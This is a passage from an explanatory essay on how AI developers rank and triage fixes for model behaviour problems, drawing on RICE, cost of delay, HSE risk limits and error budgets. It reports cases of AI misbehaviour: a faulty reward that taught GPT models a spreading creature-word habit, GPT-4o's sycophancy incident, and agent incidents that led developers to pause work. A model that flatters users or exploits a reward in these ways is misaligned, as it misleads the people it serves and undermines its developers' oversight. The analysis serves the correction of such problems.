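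Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another, so when they moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had an agent work on all ten problems at once. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten or increased refusals of harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on their alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

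For a fix like this, the developer should add up the yields for all the problems it affects, including any negative ones.

### Quick measures and retraining

Retraining takes time, so developers often try a faster fix first. They can change the instructions the model receives with every conversation, send some conversations to a different model, or withdraw the feature that causes the problem.

| Measure | Speed | Conversations it affects | Main side effect |
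|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Very fast | All those that receive it | May make other work worse |
| Routing to another model | Fast if a classifier exists | Those the classifier flags | Sends some harmless requests to a less suitable model |
| Withdrawing a feature | Very fast | All those that use the feature | Ends the good conversations too |
| Retraining | Slower | Often more than the target domain | Can cause regressions that are hard to trace |

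A new instruction is easy to add and remove, but its effects are hard to predict. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction for its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep messages short because a new model was too wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic now tests every such change more widely and introduces risky ones gradually.

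Telling a model to stop a behaviour can also make that behaviour more common. *SWAY* (2026) found that an instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models, did little for most and made others more sycophantic. *Beacon* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B an instruction aimed at its most common weakness, being swayed by the user's emotions, and the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 78.7%. Emotional framing caused 62.5% of its errors before the instruction and 68.75% afterwards, so the errors the instruction targeted rose from about 7.5% of all answers to 14.7%.

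Routing does not affect most conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Responding to strong reactions from users, the head of ChatGPT said that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

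How well routing works depends on the classifier. One that recognises 90% of the conversations in B's domain and wrongly flags 1% of those in A's would reroute 180,000 conversations that belong to B and 100,000 that don't. The harm from these errors depends on how much worse the other model is for those 100,000 conversations. Anthropic accepted wrongly rerouting some conversations when it released Claude Fable 5, which hands requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model. It chose to make the classifiers cautious, so they also catch some harmless technical work, but this let the company offer the new model sooner for everything else.

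Withdrawing a feature, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, removes all of its failures along with everything people liked about it. If the developer stopped answering questions in B's domain, it would prevent 40,000 bad conversations a month and lose 160,000 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad conversation does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. For A's domain, it would have to do more than 199 times as much.

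Retraining has sometimes had large effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model update that cut inadequate replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts worked with the company on the update, so a reduction of this size can take a lot of effort.

A developer can also use a quick fix while it prepares a better one. Suppose an instruction would remove 30% of B's cases starting today, and retraining would remove 80% but take three months. Over six months, the instruction alone would remove 72,000 cases and retraining alone would remove 96,000. Using the instruction until the retrained model is ready would remove 132,000. The developer should then test whether the new model still needs the instruction, because wording that helps one model can harm another.

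### Dividing by effort

Fixes also compete for the same people's time. Suppose one engineer could finish A's fix in one month and B's in four. Without side effects, A's fix would remove 10,000 cases a month and B's would remove 32,000. Divided by the months of work, that is 10,000 for A and 8,000 for B, so A's fix now comes first, although it would remove less than a third as many cases.

Software companies have used similar calculations for years to decide what to build. One of them is RICE, which Sean McBride devised at Intercom, a company that makes customer-service software. Intercom's *RICE* (2018) gives the formula as

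RICE score = reach × impact × confidence / effort

Reach is the number of people or events a project affects in a set period. Impact is how much it does for each of them, on a scale from 0.25 for minimal to 3 for massive. Confidence is 100%, 80% or 50%. Effort is the amount of work involved, measured in person-months.

The confidence score is meant to restrain enthusiasm for ideas with little evidence, but a single judgement about confidence can change the ranking even when nothing about the model or its users has changed. If reach times impact is the number of cases removed each month, then with full confidence in both fixes, A scores 10,000 and B scores 8,000. If the team has only medium confidence in A's fix, A drops to 8,000 and the two tie. If it has low confidence, A drops to 5,000 and B ranks first.

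Multiplying an estimate by 50% makes sense if the fix has an even chance of working and otherwise does nothing. It makes less sense if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the average result is then roughly equal to the estimate. A cautious team may also count the same doubt twice by lowering both its impact estimate and its confidence score. Tempo's *RICE score*, a guide for product managers, recommends doing more research before committing when confidence is low. For a behaviour problem, this could mean trying the fix on a small sample of conversations.

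RICE also leaves out how long a project's benefits last. Intercom describes three example projects, and its figures give these scores:

| Project | Reach per quarter | Impact | Confidence | Effort | RICE score | Score using a full year's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 3 | 100% | 2 | 675 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 80% | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 800, once only | 2 | 50% | 1 | 800 | 800 |

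Project 3 ranks first over a quarter but last over a year, because it affects its 800 customers only once. Similarly, a temporary instruction can outrank retraining if the developer counts only the next month.

The impact scale is also a problem, because its highest score is only 12 times its lowest. If confirming a delusion is hundreds of times worse than asking a needless question, the scores can't reflect that. McBride's team compared projects by their effect on a single sales measure, where differences in impact may be smaller. Intercom itself advises against treating the scores as a strict rule, since a project may have to come first if another depends on it.

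A different approach uses cost of delay, the value lost for each month that a project is late. According to O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay*, Donald Reinertsen introduced it to software development in *The Principles of Product Development Flow*. Reinertsen showed that a team with limited capacity minimizes its total loss by starting with the project that has the highest cost of delay divided by duration. *Cost of Delay Divided by Duration*, by Black Swan Farming, a consultancy that promotes the method, calls this ratio CD3.

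For a behaviour problem, the cost of delay is the number of harm-weighted cases that occur each month because the fix isn't ready. The two possible orders for A and B give these totals:

| Order | Cases while waiting for A's fix | Cases while waiting for B's fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10,000 × 1 month | 32,000 × 5 months | 170,000 |
| B first | 10,000 × 5 months | 32,000 × 4 months | 178,000 |

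Starting with A delays B's fix by one month, which allows 32,000 more cases. Starting with B delays A's fix by four months, which allows 40,000 more. A should go first because its fix takes much less time.

The calculation depends on a steady cost of delay. If B's domain were growing quickly, more than 160,000 cases would occur during the five-month wait for its fix. Teams sometimes replace the real cost with scores for value and urgency, which brings back the problem of invented numbers. Black Swan Farming's *How is Cost of Delay in SAFe calculated?* points out that a project with no value or no urgency should have no cost of delay. Adding the two scores would still give such a project a cost of delay.

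Duration also doesn't measure how many people a project needs. Black Swan Farming's *Why Duration and not Cost?* compares a feature that occupies five teams for a week with one that occupies a single team for a week. CD3 may rank them equally, although the second leaves four teams free for other work. RICE would score them differently because it counts each person's time.

The same article stresses that CD3 is for scheduling work that a company has already decided to do. It can mislead a developer that has time for only one fix. Suppose both fixes are changes to the next model's training, and the deadline for those changes is four months away. If the engineer starts with A, the fix for B will miss the deadline, and the new model will have 10,000 fewer bad conversations a month instead of 32,000 fewer. The developer should fix B, even though CD3 ranks A first.

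## When a high rate in a small group should come first

A developer that ranks problems by how much harm fixing them would remove will put a small domain first only if the failures there are especially bad or easy to fix. A high failure rate may also deserve priority because it points to a hidden fault in training, exposes individual users to more risk than anyone should have to accept, or affects a group too small to rank high by number of conversations. But psychologists have found that people overvalue proportions, and this bias may explain some of the appeal of starting with a high rate.

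### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The overall level still didn't look especially alarming.

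The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed where they clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and the instructions for one of these, called Nerdy, asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses shows how much more often Nerdy used the word than the rest of ChatGPT did:

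rate ratio = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

(This ratio is for mentions. One response can contain several goblins, so the ratio for responses with at least one may be different.)

In this case, Nerdy came first by both rate and count. It produced twice as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT combined, at 78 times the rate. At that rate, it would have produced more than the rest combined with any share of responses above about 1.3%. The high rate was useful because it showed OpenAI where to look for the cause.

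The researchers then examined reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which automatic scores, called rewards, make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. They used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". Because the compared answers were to the same task, differences between users can't explain the different scores, even if people who choose a nerdy personality talk more about fantasy games.

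OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit seems to have spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the rewarded answers later became training examples, which made the model even more likely to use the words. Researchers searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

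Because of this spread, the figures for the Nerdy domain understate the faulty reward's effect. Nerdy's attributable fraction is about 66% of the goblin mentions, but this calculation counts every goblin mention outside Nerdy as ordinary background. If the reward also caused many of those, catching it earlier would have prevented more than 66% of the mentions.

Withdrawing the feature was not enough either. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to instruct Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession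 may be hilarious*.

A goblin in a metaphor does almost no harm, so a ranking by harm-weighted count would have put this problem near the bottom. But a reward that favoured false reassurance could spread in the same way, and OpenAI says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing its models' behaviour. A large rate ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate a problem early, but not to fix it first, because once the developer knows the cause, it can estimate the yield of a fix as it would for any other problem.

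Many high rates in small domains also arise by chance. Suppose a developer samples 100 conversations from each of 100 domains, and the true failure rate is 1% in all of them. There is an 84% chance that at least one domain will show a rate of 4% or more. A second sample from that domain would usually show a rate closer to 1%. A ratio of 78 in a product with ChatGPT's traffic is far too large to be due to chance, but it is a single case. Companies seldom publish searches that found nothing, so nobody knows how often investigating a cluster like this reveals a fault in training.

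### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, faced a similar choice between protecting individuals and reducing total harm. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes two principles that regulators use. Under the utility-based principle, they compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. HSE objects that this sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Under the equity-based principle, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, which regulators usually express as a maximum risk. HSE objects that this can lead them to plan for unrealistic worst cases and to spend far more than the benefits justify.

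HSE combines the two. It treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below that limit, employers must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below a much lower boundary, HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a measure is reasonably practicable. These are its guideline figures for deaths:

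| Risk | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lower boundary for either | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Upper limit for one accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

The limit in the last row is for risk to society rather than to an individual, and neither kind of limit can replace the other. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of its 100,000 neighbours at random. Each neighbour's annual risk is only 1 in 2 million, but the accident is five times as likely as the societal limit allows. Another plant might expose a single neighbour to an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the individual limit, even though the plant could never kill 50 people. The societal limit covers cases like Rose's, where many people each face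 a small risk, and the individual limit protects someone whose death would barely change the total.

A developer could adopt a two-part rule along the same lines:

1. Deal first with any problem for which rate × harm weight is above a fixed ceiling, however small the domain.
2. Rank all the other problems by harm-weighted count.

The ceiling needs the harm weight because otherwise a harmless habit such as the goblins could exceed it. Suppose cases of problems A and B both have a weight of 1 and the ceiling is 10%. B's rate is 20%, so B comes first even though A affects more conversations. Once B's rate is down to 10%, B has 20,000 cases left and A's 50,000 come next. If the same work could have removed half of A's cases instead, starting with B prevents 20,000 cases a month when the developer could have prevented 25,000. The price of the ceiling is therefore 5,000 cases a month, which the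 developer can publish and defend. (With a ceiling of 30%, Anthropic would have had to start with spirituality, at 38%, instead of relationships.)

The ceiling should be high enough that few problems exceed it. If half of them did, the developer would be ignoring the number of affected conversations when ranking half its list. HSE says its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers.

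HSE took its individual limits from its earlier work on nuclear power stations. Its societal limit comes from a group of industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. According to Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, industry now widely uses HSE's boundaries. No public body has made a comparable judgement about chatbots, so a developer would have to choose its own limit. As with harm weights, it should choose the limit before it sees the rates.

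Putting every breach first could also use up the whole budget, because a large product may have hundreds of small domains. HSE avoids this by requiring a company above its limit to reduce the risk or stop the activity. A developer can likewise send the affected conversations to a better model or restrict the feature until the proper fix comes up in the normal ranking. But restricting a feature also blocks conversations that would have gone well.

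New features can have a lower ceiling on failure rates than existing ones. HSE generally advises against building homes near a chemical plant if the residents' annual risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its limit for the public. Refusing permission costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. Similarly, a developer can delay a new feature more easily than withdraw one that people rely on.

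As with any ranking by rate, someone could push a problem above the ceiling by defining its domain more narrowly. To prevent this, a developer could do what HSE usually does and assess the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. At a failure rate of 20%, someone who has 20 conversations a month with the chatbot in a minority language would have 48 bad conversations a year. Someone who asks about an obscure topic once a year would have one bad conversation every five years at the same rate. A ceiling of one bad conversation per person per month would protect the first user and leave the second to the ordinary ranking. The case for a ceiling is much stronger for groups of people than for rare topics, because a person's language stays the same when the subject changes.

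### Groups that never reach the top of the list

An average can hide a group at higher risk. In the late 1990s, the average annual risk of dying from a gas accident in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would usually ask for nothing more. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity about those checks, and explained that public concern had in effect overridden the average.

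Ranking by count makes this neglect permanent for a small enough group. Problem A affects 50,000 of the product's 10.2 million monthly conversations, or 0.49%. If speakers of some language have less than 0.49% of the conversations, no problem that affects only them can outrank A at equal harm weights, even if the model fails them every time. Fixing A helps them only if no problem of similar size replaces it, and new models keep bringing new problems.

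The number of affected conversations can also fall because the service is bad. If half of the people who speak the language get useless answers and give up on the chatbot, that number halves and the problem drops further down the list, even though the failure rate hasn't changed. To avoid this, a developer could estimate how much a group would use the product if it worked as well for them as for everyone else, though that is much harder to measure than actual traffic.

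Models serve some language groups worse than others. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), which tests models on the same questions in many languages, found that they did markedly worse in languages with little training text, especially African ones. Test scores like these can't supply the failure rates for a ranking, but they show that a model's average score can hide large differences in how well it serves different users. An average could also hide worse performance for patients with rare diseases, since few conversations concern any one of their conditions.

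Machine learning researchers have tried to build concern for small groups into training itself. Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. If s is each group's share of the examples and L its loss, training minimises

s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + s₃L₃ + …

so a small group has little influence, just as it has little influence on a ranking by count. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of the worst-served group instead:

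max(L₁, L₂, L₃, …)

One of their tests used pictures in which most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. A model trained normally relied on the background and did badly on the few waterbirds shown on land. The new objective alone didn't solve this, because large models can learn every training picture perfectly, and then no group has any loss left to reduce. It worked when the researchers also kept the model from fitting the training pictures so closely.

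Always putting the worst-served group first is too strict a rule. If some failures in a domain are unavoidable, for example because users never supply the facts the model needs, that domain could stay in first place forever while fixable problems go unaddressed.

A developer could combine the two approaches by ranking problems by volumeᵅ × rate, where α is a number from 0 to 1. An α of 1 ranks problems by count, and an α of 0 ranks them by rate. The order of A and B changes at an α of about 0.94, so even a slight preference for small domains would put B first. But few people could explain why α should be 0.9 instead of 0.95. Reserving some capacity is easier to explain. If the developer takes every fifth fix from the worst-served groups, no group has to wait forever, and the other problems lose at most a fifth of the fixes.

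### Whether many small harms can outweigh a large one

Even under the two-part rule, the developer adds up harms below the ceiling, and philosophers disagree about when that is legitimate. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones, a man in a television station's transmitter room. He is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, a principle must be justifiable to each person separately, so the rescuers compare Jones's complaint with one viewer's at a time, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong.

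Alastair Norcross (1997) defends adding up harms across people in *Comparing Harms*. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one because it saves many drivers a little time. He also argues by small steps. One death seems better than a great many people each suffering something slightly less bad, and that seems better than many more people each suffering something slightly milder still. If each step is right, and "better" carries over from one to the next, enough headaches can outweigh a death. A follower of Scanlon could answer the speed limit argument by saying that drivers accept a small risk in return for a benefit of their own, while Jones gets nothing from the broadcast. The argument from small steps is harder to answer because it's unclear which step to reject.

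Alex Voorhoeve (2014) takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* He allows adding, but a weaker claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. Suppose the cut-off is one-tenth of the strongest claim, and a developer has three problems to rank:

| Problem | People affected | Harm weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 100 | 100 |
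| D | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| E | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Simple addition puts E first. On Voorhoeve's view, E's harms are too small to count against C's, so D comes first, then C, then E. But if C were not on the list, E's harms would count against D's, and E would move from last place to first. Voorhoeve accepts that the choice between two options can depend on a third. This is awkward for a developer, because a report of a graver problem could reverse the order of two other fixes.

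This dispute is about how bad each harm is, so it doesn't directly support putting small groups first. A user who gets a flattering answer in B's domain has the same complaint as a user who gets an equally flattering answer in A's domain, and A's domain has more such users. When the harms are equally serious, even Scanlon favors helping the larger number of people.

A high rate matters on Scanlon's approach only if the strength of people's complaints depends on their risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. A user in B's domain, who faces 40 times the risk of a user in A's, would then have a complaint 40 times as strong, and B would come first. Some of Scanlon's followers judge complaints this way. The approach has a drawback, though, which appears in experiments on how people choose between saving a larger share and saving a larger number.

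### Why people may overvalue proportions

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked students to judge plans for getting clean water to Rwandan refugees. In one study, 162 students considered sending a plane that would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, either in a camp of 11,000 or in one of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one. They would have sent the plane in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp.

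In another study, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Most (65%) wanted more lives saved if the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28% who gave the same number for every disease had a median answer of 100.

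The preference was much weaker when the students saw the treatments side by side. The first treatment would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, the second 15,000 of 160,000 and the third 20,000 of 290,000. More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion.

Later replications gave mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, collected data from 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They confirmed the preference for the small camp twice using the plane design. But in all three repeats of another study from the original paper, which compared the water programmes indirectly through other projects, people preferred the large camp. The bias therefore depends on how the question is asked.

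Showing people the options together doesn't always remove their preference for the higher proportion. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, had 44 students respond to scenarios such as an anthrax attack on two cities. One programme would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in the first city, and the other would save 230 of the 920 at risk in the second. The students saw both options, yet favoured the higher proportion in 48% of their responses, even though more people would die. In a later study of 54 people, students who described themselves as intuitive thinkers did this more than analytical ones.

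Most participants didn't defend this preference on reflection. When Bartels asked another 70 students how much each consideration should matter, 49 gave more importance to the number saved than to the proportion. Those who had favoured proportions most tended to say that the number saved should have influenced them more.

The same habit affected everyday choices. Bartels asked students what discount on a $100 jacket would be as attractive as $10 off a $20 calculator. Many answered $50, which matches the percentage but saves five times as much money. Across two versions of this question, about a third of answers matched the percentage.

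One of Bartels's real examples is less convincing. After a parasite in Milwaukee's water made many people ill in 1993, the city set aside $89 million for improvements, including raising the share of parasites removed from about 99% to 99.999%. The share getting through would fall from 1% to 0.001%, a thousandfold drop, though Bartels calls the absolute improvement quite small. If illness is proportional to the number of parasites that get through, the improvement would prevent almost all the remaining cases. In 10 million conversations, a chatbot that improved from 99% to 99.999% good conversations would go from 100,000 failures to 100.

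These experiments don't weaken the case for investigating a high rate early. OpenAI's analysis of the Nerdy personality was useful because it led OpenAI to discover a faulty reward, regardless of how people view proportions.

The experiments are evidence against giving a higher rate extra weight throughout the ranking. In the anthrax scenario, everyone at risk will die without treatment. One programme gives each person in the smaller city a 75% chance of survival, while the other gives each person in the larger city a 25% chance. Someone who compares prospects one person at a time, as some of Scanlon's followers do, would have to choose the smaller city and let five more people die. Most of the students in Bartels's experiments thought on reflection that the number saved should matter more.

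A ceiling doesn't lead to that choice, because the ceiling applies to the risk people face before the developer acts. Both cities start with the same risk, so neither has priority under the ceiling, and the rule favours the option that saves more lives. The two-part rule can therefore protect people at unusually high risk without favouring every fix that solves a large share of a small problem.

The argument from fairness still holds in part. Each experiment involved a single choice, so the results can't settle what a developer owes to a group that comes last in every round. But people can easily mistake the pleasure of almost eliminating a small problem for concern about a small group. A developer can check for this by making the case for B without percentages. "We could solve most of it" isn't persuasive until someone says how many bad conversations that would prevent, while "Each speaker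 of this language gets four bad conversations a month" is still a reason to act.

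## Triage of live incidents

The rankings so far assume that a developer has had time to sample conversations, check its classifier and estimate what each fix would remove. When users start reporting a new problem, the developer has done none of this. It has to triage the problem, which means deciding how urgent it is before knowing the cause, the rate or the number of people affected. At this stage, the developer mostly has to decide what to contain immediately. It can return to the ordinary ranking once it has stopped the damage and can measure what is left.

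### Severity levels

Technology companies commonly give each incident a severity level, which determines who responds and how fast. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) defines the highest priority, P0, as a bug that everyone drops other work to fix.

A developer can set the severity level early by looking at the worst plausible harm, since a single conversation may be enough to reveal it. If an assistant has deleted one user's data, the developer knows that data loss is possible, but not yet how often it happens. Growth and reversibility also matter. A count taken in the morning may be far too low by night, and a user may never recover a deleted file, whereas they can ignore a flattering reply the next day.

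The last input is whether the developer can contain the problem without understanding it, usually by going back to an earlier version. Containment has a cost, because the earlier version lacks whatever the new one improved. It is worthwhile when

chance that the problem is real > harm from containing it / harm it would prevent

Suppose a rollback would make 1,000 conversations slightly worse, and the suspected problem would make 10,000 worse by the same amount. The developer should roll back if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the problem is real. If the problem harmed each conversation ten times as much as the rollback would, anything above a 1% chance would be enough. So a developer can be right to act on a report that later turns out to be mistaken.

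In 2026, AI developers paused training and other work after very few incidents involving agents, because the severity of those incidents mattered more than their number.

### When a small problem is growing

Problem A affects a steady 50,000 conversations a month, or about 1,667 a day. Suppose a new problem, F, affects ten conversations on its first day, and the daily number doubles each day after that. A case of F is as harmful as a case of A.

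| Day | New cases of F | Total cases of F | Total cases of A since day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,667 |
| 4 | 80 | 150 | 6,667 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 2,550 | 13,333 |
| 9 | 2,560 | 5,110 | 15,000 |
| 11 | 10,240 | 20,470 | 18,333 |

F overtakes A in daily cases on day 9 and in total cases on day 11. For any growing problem, the time until its daily count matches that of a stable one is

doubling time × log₂(stable daily count / growing problem's daily count)

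Here that is 1 × log₂(1,667 / 10), or about 7.4 days after day 1. A mistake in the doubling time affects this estimate much more than a mistake in the first count. If the developer had missed half of F's cases on day 1, F would catch up only one day earlier than expected, but if F doubled every two days instead of every day, it would take 14.8 days.

The developer must also allow for the time a fix takes. If fixing F takes five days, work has to start on day 4 for the fix to be ready when F overtakes A. On day 4, F has 80 cases, about 5% of A's, so a ranking by current count would put it far down the list.

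Early growth is hard to tell from chance, though. If F had a steady 15 cases a day, the cases from two days would split at least as unevenly as 10 and 20 about one time in ten. A third day with 40 cases would almost rule out a steady rate. Reports can also increase because people have read about a problem and started looking for it, so the developer should count failures in a sample of conversations if it can.

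A problem can keep doubling only until it has reached every conversation in which it could occur. If that limit is 500 conversations a day for F, F will never overtake A. The developer often knows the limit when the growth comes from its own rollout of an update. Suppose it gives a new model to 1% of users, then 2%, then 4%. The number of affected conversations doubles each time, but the failure rate among users of the new model stays the same. The growth therefore doesn't show up in that rate, but the developer can tell from the rollout plan how far the problem can spread and how to stop it.

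A gradual rollout also gives engineers more time to respond. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that must work 99.999% of the time. A complete outage would use up a month's allowance of failures in 26 seconds. If a faulty update goes to only 1% of users first, the allowance lasts 43 minutes.

### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, call that allowance an error budget. They begin with a service level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over a set period. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. In Thurgood's example, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed to fail 1,000 of them.

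The burn rate measures how fast the service is using its budget:

burn rate = current error rate / error rate the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. At 10, a 30-day budget lasts three days. Google recommends these starting points for a 30-day budget:

| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page an engineer at once |
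| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page an engineer at once |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | File a ticket for the next working day |

Several thresholds are better than one because a single threshold misses slow failures. An alert that fires only above a burn rate of 36 would never fire at a rate of 35, which exhausts the budget in 20.5 hours.

The budget also determines what engineers work on after an incident. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks stops all releases except security fixes and P0 work. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, with at least one P0 task to address the root cause. The policy allows exceptions, for example when another team's service caused the outage. It describes the freeze as permission to focus on reliability, not as a punishment.

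If a developer sets an error budget for bad conversations, separate budgets for each domain rank problems by failure rate, while a single budget for the whole product ranks them by number of affected conversations. Suppose the target is that 99% of conversations go well. With separate budgets, problem A's 0.5% failure rate is a burn rate of 0.5, which is too low to trigger an alert. Problem B's 20% failure rate is a burn rate of 20, which would page an engineer about 43 minutes after the problem began. If the whole product shares one budget of 102,000 bad conversations a month, A uses 49% of it and B uses 39%.

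Separate budgets work badly for very small domains. In one of Google's examples, a service gets ten requests an hour. A single failure gives an hourly error rate of 10%, a burn rate of 100 against a 99.9% target, and uses 13.9% of the month's budget. An engineer would get a page for what may be a meaningless glitch. Google suggests combining small services that could fail for the same reason, but warns that one of them could then fail completely without setting off an alert. Alerts that cover a longer period can catch such failures eventually. If a chatbot's rare languages were all combined into one domain, one language could likewise fail completely without setting off an alert.

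Error budgets also count every failure equally. A developer would have to weight failures by harm, or keep severe ones out of the budget and respond to each one, as Google suggests for services that handle a few high-value requests.

### Anthropic's three bugs

The apparent size of a problem can depend heavily on where and when someone measures it. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which overlapped in August and early September 2025.

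The first fault began on 5 August. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

| Group measured | Affected share |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, at first | 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
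| Claude Code users active in the period, with at least one misrouted message | about 30% |
| Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | less than 0.0004% |

Each of these figures could have led to a different severity level. Against a target of 99.9% good replies, a failure rate of 0.8% is a burn rate of 8 and 16% is a burn rate of 160. The figure for Vertex AI would not register, so an engineer who looked only at Google Cloud would have seen almost nothing wrong.

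The share of Claude Code users affected could reach 30% while the share of requests affected stayed much lower, because each user sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user would need about 44 requests to have a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two requests would be enough. In reality the chances were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got one bad reply after another while others noticed nothing.

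The share stayed low for more than three weeks and then rose as much as twentyfold within days of an unrelated change. Extrapolating the early figures would not have predicted this rise.

Two more faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other came from a change in how Claude picks each next word. While fixing a known error, engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper fault, and the model sometimes dropped the most probable next word.

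An alert based on burn rate would have needed a program that could recognise a bad reply. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose, but each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them at first to that day's traffic change.

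Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach some platforms. The known scope was still growing on 12 September, when Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its status page log, *Model output quality* (2025). Ten minutes later, it posted that it had found the causes.

The Sonnet 4 rollback is a good example of containing a suspected fault before confirming it. Engineers suspected that the word-picking fault affected this model but could not reproduce it there. They rolled the change back anyway, which risked losing a small improvement but could stop a fault they couldn't measure.

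### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that led to its worst-known sycophancy incident. The test results beforehand were misleadingly positive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that most of its standard evaluations looked good and that, in a small test, users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

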